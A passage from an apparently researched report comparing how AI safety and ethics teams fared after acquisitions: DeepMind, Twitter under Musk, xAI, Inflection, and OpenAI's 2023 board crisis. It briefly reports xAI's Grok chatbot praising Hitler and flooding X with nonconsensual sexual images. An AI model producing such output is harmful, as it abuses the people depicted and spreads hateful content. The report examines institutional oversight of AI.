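| Safety staff | Grew under Google; about 90 then left the lab for another department | Moderate: several dated figures, but for different teams |
| Authority | Informal influence rose after 2023 and fell in 2026; no independent body lasted | Moderate on formal structure, weak on individual releases |
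| Publications | Many years of open safety research, followed by tighter publication rules | Moderate |
| Commitments | Ethics board and weapons exclusion gone; Google's safety framework added in 2024 | Strong on the weapons exclusion, weaker on the unpublished 2014 terms |

The authority of DeepMind's safety staff is the hardest to judge, because they may have delayed or changed models in private, and Google would have little reason to announce it. The public record does show that the final decision always belonged to Google executives. Safety staff had the most influence when Hassabis ran the lab, but this depended on him keeping the job. By the end of August 2026, neither Hassabis nor Dean was running Google's AI development.

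### Did Google support the mission or outlast it?

The favourable reading is that Google paid for safety research that no independent lab could then afford. DeepMind's researchers had secure salaries, large amounts of computing power and colleagues who were building some of the world's most advanced systems. In 2017 they worked with OpenAI on training AI systems from human preferences, which later became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. Small non-profits could not have done much of this, and a donor's bankruptcy could have ended their work within a week.

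The weakness of this reading is that Google's money also paid for making AI more powerful, and probably much more of it went to that than to safety. The purchase also helped start a race, because fear of Google controlling advanced AI was one reason Musk and others founded OpenAI. Counting only the safety papers would leave out both effects.

Critics such as Kirsch and Turner read the same history as promises that failed when they conflicted with Google's business interests. The timing mostly supports them. The health panel ended when Google wanted a global health business, and Google dropped the weapons exclusion when military AI contracts were becoming more valuable. The responsibility team moved when Google was trying to catch up with its competitors. The promises that lasted longest were those that interfered little with Google's business. DeepMind kept its London base and much of its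 research freedom for nine years, until ChatGPT made it urgent for Google to have one large team building products.

Ownership may not be the main cause, however. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024 without any takeover, which suggests that competition and government demand can lead independent companies to weaken such promises too. But Anthropic, which Turner contrasts with Google, kept its limits on military use in 2026 when the Pentagon threatened it. An independent lab can therefore refuse, though it may choose not to, whereas Google DeepMind's staff could only petition people who worked for Google.

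The critics are more convincing on authority and commitments, and the favourable reading is more convincing on jobs and research. This suggests that if a lab were sold in distress, many of its safety researchers could keep working for a rich buyer, but promises about who controls their work would be weak from the start. The lab might also have less time than DeepMind did. Google could wait nine years before merging DeepMind with its other AI researchers because it had plenty of money and, for most of that time, no urgent competitor. In a general crisis, a buyer would probably be short of money too and might want the lab's staff working on its products within months.

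## Twitter's ethics and safety teams after the 2022 takeover

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, partly with borrowed money that Twitter itself had to repay. Eight days later he dismissed its machine-learning ethics team, during a week in which he laid off about half of the company's employees. Google, by comparison, waited nine years after buying DeepMind before folding it into a larger AI group.

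### A purchase that put Twitter in debt

Banks agreed to lend $13 billion secured against Twitter, according to Business Standard. In this kind of deal, called a leveraged buyout, the buyer borrows part of the price and the acquired company has to repay the loans from its own earnings.

Twitter was not close to failing, but it was losing money. It lost $1.14 billion in 2020 and $221 million in 2021, and it already had more than $4.2 billion of long-term debt, Fortune (2022) reports. The new loans carried interest rates from about 6% to 11%. Interest would come to roughly $1 billion a year, almost a fifth of Twitter's 2021 revenue of about $5.1 billion.

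Twitter's interest bill could also grow. Part of the debt had a rate 4.75 percentage points above a market benchmark, and the benchmark rose by nearly three points in the months after Musk announced the deal, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. That rise adds almost $30 million a year in interest on every $1 billion borrowed this way. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Has a Bigger Problem Than Bots* (2022) had warned in May that the interest left Twitter very little margin for error.

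The interest put pressure on salaries, a cost that Musk could cut quickly. If each of Twitter's roughly 7,500 employees cost $200,000 a year, covering $1 billion of interest from salaries alone would have meant cutting 5,000 jobs. Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that the workforce had shrunk by more than that, from just under 8,000 to about 1,500.

Musk defended the first layoffs by saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Interest on the debt from the purchase was $1 billion a year, or $2.7 million a day. If his figure included that interest, the purchase had caused about two-thirds of the loss. Advertisers were also pausing their spending, which made the cash shortage worse.

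Other technology companies were cutting jobs too. Meta laid off 11,000 people that month, or 13% of its workforce, and closed a 50-person machine-learning research team, according to VentureBeat. Meta made these cuts without a new owner or buyout debt, which suggests that Twitter might have lost some staff without the takeover, but probably nowhere near half of them in a week.

### The machine-learning ethics team

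Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's owner) studied whether Twitter's algorithms treated people unfairly. Its leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had run responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture and founded a start-up, Parity AI, in November 2020. Twitter hired her and her team two months later, and Parity continued under new leadership, according to Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021).

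One of the team's best-known projects began in 2020, when users complained that the software Twitter used to crop large photographs for previews seemed to prefer white faces to Black ones. The software predicted which point in a picture people would be most likely to look at and centred the crop there. In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) tested it on photographs of celebrities in four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they joined one random photograph from each group side by side, recorded which face the software chose, and repeated this 10,000 times.

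The software chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. Without bias, it would have chosen each group about half the time. It favoured women over men more strongly than white people over Black people.

The software made these differences worse by always picking the single highest-scoring point. A face that scored slightly higher was chosen every time that picture appeared, and the other person could be left out of the preview. The racial bias also depended on the whole picture, since the preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored each photograph separately. Dark backgrounds might have made lighter skin stand out, though the researchers could not confirm this.

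Yee and colleagues recommended ending this kind of cropping, because even a perfectly balanced algorithm would take the choice away from the person posting the picture. The month their paper appeared, Twitter began showing most photographs uncropped in its phone apps. The company changed its product in the direction its researchers wanted, but this does not prove that the researchers could have forced the change on reluctant managers.

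A second study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021), looked at posts by legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. When Twitter started using machine learning in 2016 to choose which posts people saw, it left a random 1% of users with the old timeline, which showed the newest posts first. The study compared this group, nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users whose timelines the algorithm ranked.

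Their measure was the extra reach that ranking gave a party's posts. An amplification of 0% means that both groups of users were equally likely to see them, and 100% means that users with the ranked timeline were twice as likely to. In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one:

| Country | Main left-wing party | Main right-wing party |
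| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% |

Only Germany showed no statistically significant difference. The researchers found no link between party and amplification for individual politicians, and they did not know what caused the difference between parties. They thought their figures probably understated the effect of ranking, because users with the old timeline still saw posts that other people had found through the algorithm.

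In 2021 the team also released the cropping software and offered outsiders prizes for showing how it could cause harm, a contest that Gizmodo describes as the first of its kind. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to see what raised their scores. He received $3,500 for finding that the software gave higher scores to faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned, biases that Twitter's own study had not tested.

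### The end of the ethics team

About three weeks before the takeover closed, the team's researchers published a paper on bias in content moderation without waiting for peer review, and they rushed to publish several others, according to a Wired report relayed by Business Insider. One researcher told Wired, "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed."

But the team had also paused some of its work. ForkLog reports that Chowdhury spoke of a pause a week before the layoffs and said the researchers had clear instructions not to cause trouble. They may have been publishing finished work while starting nothing new, so someone counting papers could mistake the period before a takeover for a productive one.

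On 4 November the company dismissed all or nearly all of the team. VentureBeat reports that everyone lost their job, while Business Insider says that one person stayed.

The debt explains why Musk wanted large cuts, but it doesn't explain the cut to the ethics team very well. A team of 20 at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year, or 0.4% of the interest bill. However, a company that plans to lose most of its employees may keep only those it needs to run the service and sell advertising. The ethics team would have been vulnerable even if Musk had nothing against its research.

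Outside researchers lost access to Twitter's data soon afterwards. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted after the layoffs that Musk had seemed to support more openness about how the platform worked when he announced his bid. Yet by May 2023 academics were struggling to replace the data service they had used for years, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). With the ethics team also gone, far fewer people inside or outside the company could check its algorithms.

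### Trust and safety staff

Twitter's trust and safety department was much larger than the ethics team and did different work. Its staff wrote the rules on abuse, built tools to detect it, and decided what to remove.

The first round of layoffs spared most of Twitter's trust and safety department. Yoel Roth, who ran it, said it had lost about 15% of its people, compared with about half across the company. He resigned within a week, and many others quit or were laid off later that month.

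In December Musk disbanded the Trust and Safety Council, a volunteer group of human rights leaders and academics that had advised Twitter since 2016, according to The New Daily (2025). Like DeepMind's health panel, the council could criticise the company but not overrule it, and the company could disband it at any time.

The most detailed staffing figures come from Australia's online safety regulator. In June 2023 it used its legal powers to demand information from the company, which became X the following month. The eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, published in January 2024, gives these changes between the takeover and the end of May 2023:

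| Staff | Change |
| --- | --- |
| All trust and safety staff, worldwide | −30% |
| Trust and safety staff, Asia Pacific | −45% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | −80% |
| Moderators employed directly by the company | −52% |
| Public policy staff, worldwide | −78% |
| Public policy staff, Australia | −100% |

Headcount fell by 30% overall, but the cuts were much deeper among engineers and directly employed moderators. Some other large group must have shrunk by less than 30%, most likely moderators who worked for outside contractors. The combined figure therefore doesn't show that Twitter lost most of the engineers who built its safety tools.

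These figures also weaken the claim that Musk singled out trust and safety. Twitter's whole workforce shrank by about 80%. The number of safety engineers fell by about the same proportion, and the number of moderators fell by less. The ethics team lost a larger share of its staff than either group.

The figures came from the company, which had a motive to make the cuts look small. The regulator complained that some of the company's original answers were incorrect, irrelevant or seriously incomplete, even after two deadline extensions. Still, no outsider had better access to the company's staffing records, and the answers it gave were unflattering.

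According to the same answers, the median time to respond to users' reports rose by 20% for public posts and by 75% for direct messages. The delay for direct messages was more serious because the company relied entirely on users to report hateful ones. It also had no full-time staff who worked only on hateful conduct, although broader teams covered the subject. One would expect fewer staff to respond more slowly, but a rise in reports could have caused some of the delay.

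### Hate speech after the purchase

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, made an early attempt to measure what happened on the platform. They chose 49 hateful words and searched for them in five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They then used software to remove posts that were probably not abusive or were mainly pornographic. For comparison, they counted posts containing the common word "thing".

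Hateful posts rose sharply after the purchase, while ordinary posts stayed fairly steady. The researchers also followed 195 users who had posted hate speech in October or November, and found that the hateful share of their posts quadrupled immediately after Musk took over. The quadrupling probably exaggerates the change, since if hateful posts became more common after the purchase, more of these users would have entered the sample through posts they made then.

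In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) extended the data to 9 June 2023. They estimated that posts containing hate speech rose about 50%, from 2,179 per week before the purchase to 3,246 per week afterwards. Ordinary posts rose by 8%, so hate speech became about 38% more common relative to ordinary posts (1.49 ÷ 1.08 = 1.38). Posts with transphobic slurs rose the most, by 260%.

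The earlier data had shown hate speech roughly doubling. The difference comes partly from the longer period and partly from the researchers dropping an insult about intelligence, which people often used without attacking any particular group. The researchers read 100 of the posts that their software had selected and judged 91 clearly harmful. Their finding that hate speech increased is fairly solid, though the size of the increase depends on the word list.

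None of this shows that the staff cuts caused the rise in hate speech. Musk dismissed staff, reinstated banned accounts and loosened the rules within a few weeks, while some users left for rival networks and others may have joined or returned. Hate speech also began rising just before the purchase, when the old staff and rules were still in place, perhaps because some users expected Musk to be more tolerant.

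Comparing languages might help separate the effects of the staff cuts from those of the new rules. If Twitter lost most of its moderators for one language but few for another, and applied the same new rules to both, a larger rise in the first would suggest that the staff cuts contributed. Hickey and colleagues studied only posts in English, and the company had ended their access to its data by the time they finished.

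### The company's own account

Musk said in November 2022 that people were seeing less hate speech than before he bought Twitter, and in December that views of it were still falling. He did not explain how the company measured this. The company's policy was to remove fewer hateful posts but show them to fewer people, so his claims could be true even if the number of hateful posts had risen.

The 2025 study makes it unlikely that views of hateful posts fell in the first half of 2023. The study had no data on views from before the purchase, so it used likes, which tended to rise and fall with views. Hateful posts received 70% more likes in an average week after the purchase than before it, and each hateful post received slightly more likes on average. The company may also have counted different posts as hateful, since it regards "cisgender" as a slur.

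X reported in September 2024 that it had suspended about 5.3 million accounts in the first half of that year, compared with 1.6 million in the first half of 2022. This shows that X was still enforcing some of its rules. But the rise is weak evidence that the platform had become safer, because it could reflect better enforcement or more offenders.

### What carries over to an AI lab

The ethics team is a better guide than the moderators to what might happen to an AI lab's safety researchers. It was a small group that studied its employer's own systems and sometimes published embarrassing results. Users notice slower responses within months of moderators leaving, but the problems that departed researchers would have found may stay hidden for years. The loss of staff who test new AI models would be somewhere between the two in visibility, because outsiders might notice shorter or missing test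 reports at the next release.

Twitter is an imperfect comparison for AI labs because of Musk's own views. He called himself a "free speech absolutist" and wanted looser moderation before he owned the company, so he might have cut these teams even without the debt. He also took Twitter private, which left no public shareholders to object. A large listed company buying an AI lab would answer to more people and might care more about its reputation. Because Twitter took on the debt and the new owner on the same day, it is impossible to tell from its history alone which did more damage.

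The Twitter case shows how an owner can escape scrutiny. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a 2023 study of Twitter, found that the timeline algorithm amplified Musk's account far more than any other. The news site Platformer had reported that Twitter deliberately boosted his posts, which Musk denied. The company told the Australian regulator that it did not artificially amplify anyone. Before the takeover, Twitter's ethics team could have investigated this with the company's own data.

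The Twitter case also provides little evidence about formal promises. The company left the EU's voluntary disinformation code in 2023 but remained bound by a US Federal Trade Commission order on privacy. It had no body charged with protecting its mission that might have resisted Musk.

Twitter's new debt came from the purchase, whereas a lab in a distressed sale would already have bills it could not pay, and a rich buyer could relieve the pressure by paying them. Another leveraged buyout is also less likely in a general crisis, because banks might refuse to lend. Banks normally sell buyout loans quickly, but Twitter's lenders were still holding theirs in August 2024. According to Fortune (2024), no buyout debt had stayed on banks' books for so long since Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

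Job cuts would save an AI developer much less, relative to its bills, than they saved Twitter. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, Musk's cuts would have saved about $1.3 billion annually, more than the interest on Twitter's debt. Anthropic's computing commitments are so large that the savings from dismissing its entire staff would cover only a small part of them. A buyer would have a stronger financial reason to move computing capacity from safety researchers to products than to cut the researchers' jobs. The researchers could then stay employed but be unable to do much of their work.

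## xAI, Inflection and other recent absorptions

Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. Less than two weeks later, former employees told reporters that xAI's safety team had stopped functioning. But the purchase cannot explain all of the trouble at xAI, because much of the evidence of it dates from before SpaceX bought the company.

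### xAI's early promises

Musk founded xAI in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). He set it up in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report on it. This was formally stricter than Anthropic's duty to report to its shareholders every two years.

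xAI reportedly gave up this status on 9 May 2024, more than ten months before it merged with X. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays the story from CNBC, which relied on state records. xAI had apparently never published the reports expected of it. A lawyer for Musk was still describing the company as a public benefit corporation a year later, in court filings against OpenAI.

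If CNBC is right, xAI dropped its main legal promise to the public while it was still independent and while Musk was in court accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. A jury rejected that claim in May 2026.

### Before and after the mergers

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its share listing, dates xAI's merger with X to 28 March 2025 and SpaceX's purchase of xAI to 2 February 2026. The table sorts the main events by those dates.

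| Period | Co-founders who left | Other events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the merger with X | Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy | xAI reportedly drops its benefit status |
| Between the two mergers | Igor Babuschkin, Greg Yang | Grok, xAI's chatbot, praises Hitler; xAI dismisses Devin Kim, who says he had raised safety concerns; Grok floods X with nonconsensual sexual images |
| After SpaceX's purchase | Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba | At least 11 engineers announce that they are leaving; Musk reorganises the company |

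Six of xAI's 12 founders had left by 11 February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Four left before SpaceX bought the company, and Yang gave health as his reason. Ba's departure is the most relevant here because he led both research and safety. He announced it eight days after the purchase took effect, and Nolan found no clear explanation for why he left.

xAI had been offering Grok to X's users since November 2023, long before it merged with X, so the merger is not an obvious cause of the scandals that followed. Governments pressured xAI over Grok's sexual images, and after some delay the company said it had changed Grok to block them.

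Musk controlled X, xAI and SpaceX throughout, so neither merger changed who was in charge, and xAI is a poor guide to what a new owner would do. It is more useful as an example of what happens when an expensive AI developer needs a larger company's money. Sceptics saw SpaceX's purchase of xAI as a way to pay for xAI's chips and electricity. SpaceX's accounts, restated to include xAI and X, show a net loss of $4.9 billion in 2025 and another $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026. This need for money makes the deal look more like a rescue than Google's purchase of DeepMind did, although xAI had not publicly run out of money.

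### The claim that xAI's safety team had gone

A former employee told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI" (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, February 2026). The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a source as saying there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to this account, Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

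Many news sites repeated these statements, but they came from the same two former employees. Ha (2026), in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?*, notes that at least one had left before the February departures. That person may have been describing xAI as it was before SpaceX bought it.

Some of the people who left in February gave reasons unrelated to safety. Vahid Kazemi wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing and that it was boring. Others were starting companies, some with money they received from the SpaceX deal. A merger can prompt departures by making employees rich enough to leave. That would be less likely in a distressed sale, because lenders and senior investors might take most of the proceeds and leave little for employees who hold shares.

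Still, other evidence fits the two employees' account. By February xAI had also lost Vincent Stark, its head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on its models' personality and behaviour. Musk presented a new structure at a staff meeting, and it reportedly included no safety team. He said the company had parted with some people to "improve speed of execution". This evidence doesn't show how many people worked on safety, but a company with a strong safety team would probably have named someone to run it.

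According to CryptoRank, Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed safety departments as powerless bodies meant to reassure outsiders, and argued that Tesla and SpaceX made the safest cars and rockets without a separate safety department.

He has a point about power, as the fate of DeepMind's health panel and Twitter's Trust and Safety Council showed. But making safety everyone's job does not give anyone the authority to stop a release. An engineer who finds a serious problem the day before a launch still has to persuade a manager to delay it, and that manager may be under orders to move faster.

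The comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. Outsiders can crash-test a car, and an American company needs a government licence to launch a rocket, but no American agency had to approve Grok before xAI released it. SpaceX's safety record is also disputed. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries among its workers, including one death, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture. SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains its staff extensively.

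### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and was soon promoted to a senior position. On 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares, he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful dismissal. He says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, and that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on the subject. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) gives the same outline. No court had ruled on his allegations when he filed, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters.

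Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored those instructions, whereas The Verge's source blames Musk himself. Both could be partly right if Musk wanted tests for extreme dangers, such as help with weapons, but regarded limits on offensive content as censorship. Kim's complaint covers both kinds of risk, so evidence from the case might help resolve the disagreement.

If his account is true, the dismissal happened about five months before SpaceX bought xAI and shows that safety staff there had little protection even when one of the founders was formally responsible for safety. In early June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that had received money from FTX, named Kim as its president. He still worked in AI safety but could no longer examine Grok from the inside.

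### What SpaceX told investors about AI safety

SpaceX warns in its prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry "heightened risks", including explicit content, misinformation and exploitative images. It discloses investigations in several countries into claims that people used its AI products to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults. It also says new laws could force it to change or withdraw its less restricted modes.

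These warnings show that SpaceX knew about the dangers of these modes and was still offering them in June 2026, four months after it took over. They are little evidence of how well SpaceX manages the risks, because companies list possible harms in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

Legal costs could give an owner a reason to employ some safety staff. By December 2025, SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible losses in litigation, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexual images, according to WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. A team of 100 people at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, less than a tenth of that reserve. But this reason applies much more to staff who prevent harms that soon lead to lawsuits than to researchers who study whether a future system might deceive its developers, because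 nobody can yet sue over such deception.

SpaceX also acknowledges that restructuring its AI business may bring "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition". Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group wrote to complain that the filing left out a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group also asked whether SpaceX should have considered writing down the value of xAI's assets after losing so many staff. Its complaint treated the departures as a loss of value to shareholders, which is a separate concern from whether anyone was still testing Grok.

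Safety staff who disagree with Musk have nobody above him to turn to. SpaceX expected that after the listing he would hold enough special voting shares to elect the whole board, and only holders of those shares can remove him as chief executive. Anthropic's founders also have a lot of voting power, but the company's trust can appoint a majority of the directors.

xAI's computing power now has another use as well. SpaceX rents spare capacity to Anthropic, and its prospectus lists the choice between internal and outside customers as a source of difficulty. Any safety researcher at xAI who needs chips for an experiment is competing with paying customers as well as with the teams training Grok.

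The evidence suggests that xAI's safety work was already weak when SpaceX bought the company, and there is little sign that SpaceX strengthened that work in the following months. Safety work at a lab heading for a distressed sale could also weaken before the sale. Managers might cut it to save money or release products faster, and the best safety researchers might leave before a buyer appeared. Even a well-intentioned buyer would then have to rebuild the team.

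### Inflection and Microsoft

Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation founded in 2022 by Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. Suleyman was one of the DeepMind founders who had reportedly asked Google for an ethics board. Inflection's main product was Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind and offer emotional support. In July 2023 the company signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to test new models for dangers before release.

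In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan left Inflection to start Microsoft AI, a new Microsoft division that hired nearly all of Inflection's 70 employees. Microsoft paid $650 million to license Inflection's technology, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier, so this was not clearly a distressed sale.

Nearly all of Inflection's employees moved to Microsoft, so most of its safety staff probably did too. The number who moved and their assignments there aren't public. Some may have continued their safety work, while others may have joined product teams.

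Inflection remained a public benefit corporation, so its directors still had a legal duty to consider the public interest. But most of its people who could build advanced models had gone to Microsoft, which has no such duty. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection turned towards selling AI to businesses.

Microsoft had signed the same White House commitments as Inflection, so the researchers moved from one signatory to another. This was lucky, because nothing in the deal's structure required the new employer to be a signatory. If Microsoft had not signed the commitments, the researchers could not have brought Inflection's promises with them.

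The deal affected users differently from investors. Inflection kept its chatbot Pi running after most of the people who had built it left. A chatbot that offers emotional support may have unhappy or vulnerable users, and its developers learn from experience where it fails those users. A licence-and-hire deal can leave such a product with people who know it much less well.

Britain's competition regulator decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It let the deal stand because Inflection had only a small share of the British market. The regulator would probably clear the purchase of a small lab with an excellent safety team just as easily, because its job is to protect competition and buying a lab with few customers would seem to do competition little harm.

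### Buying the people who do the testing

Independent testing firms can lose more than a lab does when a larger company buys them, because much of their value lies in having no stake in the result. If an AI developer buys a firm that tests models for several of its rivals, the rivals may stop giving the firm early access to unreleased systems, since its staff now work for a competitor. The firm might also find it harder to publish a bad result about its new owner, though it could gain more money and much closer access to the owner's models. A buyer that doesn't develop leading models, such as a security company, would create less of a conflict of interest, but it might still steer the firm towards problems that customers will pay to solve.

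When Rumman Chowdhury's ethics team moved from her start-up, Parity AI, to Twitter, it gained access to data that outsiders could not get. If its members had stayed independent, they would have known less about Twitter's systems, but Musk could not have dismissed them.

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data, and many outside researchers get the models they study there, so the purchase raises a concern about their access. It is too recent to show whether Nvidia will keep its promise. A useful sign would be whether researchers can still download models, including Nvidia's own, and publish unfavourable results about them on the same terms as before.

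### The four outcomes at xAI and Inflection

| Outcome | xAI after SpaceX's purchase | Inflection after the Microsoft deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff | The founder who led safety left; former employees say the team had collapsed; headcount unknown | Nearly all employees moved to Microsoft; number doing safety work unknown |
| Authority | Nobody independent can overrule Musk; internal rules on releases unknown | Unknown |
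| Publications | Unknown | Unknown |
| Commitments | Benefit status reportedly dropped before either merger | Benefit status stayed with Inflection; Microsoft had signed the same White House commitments, but their effect on the team's work is unknown |

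## OpenAI in November 2023: a takeover that stopped short

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which offered to hire everyone at the company. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The staff stayed at OpenAI, but their near-move showed how a larger company could absorb a lab without buying it. Four months later, Microsoft hired nearly all the employees of Inflection; OpenAI had been about 11 times as large.

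Much of the detail comes from private messages and sworn testimony made public in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the documents and describes them as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whose account of Altman's firing was right.

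### The board's powers and Microsoft's

A non-profit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive. A majority of directors could also remove any other director without warning. The business was in a for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining".

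Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the for-profit arm. It had no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products. It could also block a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. According to an OpenAI memo from 2019, such decisions needed the approval of investors who had put in most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85%.

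OpenAI's need for money affected its priorities well before the crisis. Mira Murati, who later became its chief technology officer, noted in 2022 that the goal people inside the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft wanted to see that figure before investing up to $10 billion more.

The non-profit kept one important protection, because Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence and the board would decide when OpenAI had built it. But the exclusion limited only what Microsoft could take from OpenAI, so it would not have applied if the researchers had moved to Microsoft and built such a system there.

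### The dismissal

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, excerpts from his October 2025 testimony that a user posted on LessWrong. He waited until several directors had left and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority. He then sent D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak.

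Part of the memo concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a colleague thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed that review. If this was true, Altman was trying to get around the people responsible for checking his company's products. But Sutskever had heard the story only from Murati, and he admitted under oath that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how much authority OpenAI's safety reviewers had.

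The directors told Murati on the evening of 16 November that she would become interim chief executive. They dismissed Altman at noon the next day and removed Brockman from the board. Murati told Microsoft of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it. In public the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and a few other researchers resigned within hours.

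### Microsoft's offer

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (short for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and were ready to file them when the state office opened on Monday.

Nadella announced on Sunday night that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. According to California Insider, he later testified that he made the offer because employees were planning to quit en masse. He said it was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it would be worse if they all joined a competitor.

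Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, including their unvested shares, or roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI, but less than a third of the $86 billion valuation investors were then preparing to give the company. Microsoft could therefore have obtained most of what made OpenAI valuable for much less than the price of buying it, leaving the other investors with shares in a company that had lost its staff.

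OpenAI's directors had no obvious legal way to stop this. California does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. OpenAI could still have sued over stolen trade secrets, but Microsoft's licence would have made such a case harder to win.

### The employees' letter and the share sale

By Monday, 20 November, the board had chosen another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. In response, 745 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

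Many of them had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at the $86 billion valuation, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee hoping to sell $2 million of shares might have received nothing if OpenAI collapsed. Because Microsoft had promised to match their pay and shares, they risked less of that money by threatening to leave.

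It is impossible to tell how many signed for financial reasons. Some employees admired Altman, others may have thought the board had acted recklessly, and Toner later said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his shares. The letter did not commit anyone to leaving. Some of the 745 might have stayed at OpenAI or gone to another company, so the number of signatures is a better measure of pressure on the board than of how many people Microsoft would have gained.

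### The proposed merger with Anthropic

While Microsoft was preparing its subsidiary, OpenAI's directors were discussing a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and at least one other person from the company. Sutskever said the Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly.

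Sutskever opposed merging with Anthropic. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly disputed his account of the talks, according to the Marketing AI Institute. At the trial, she called a merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, citing The Verge.

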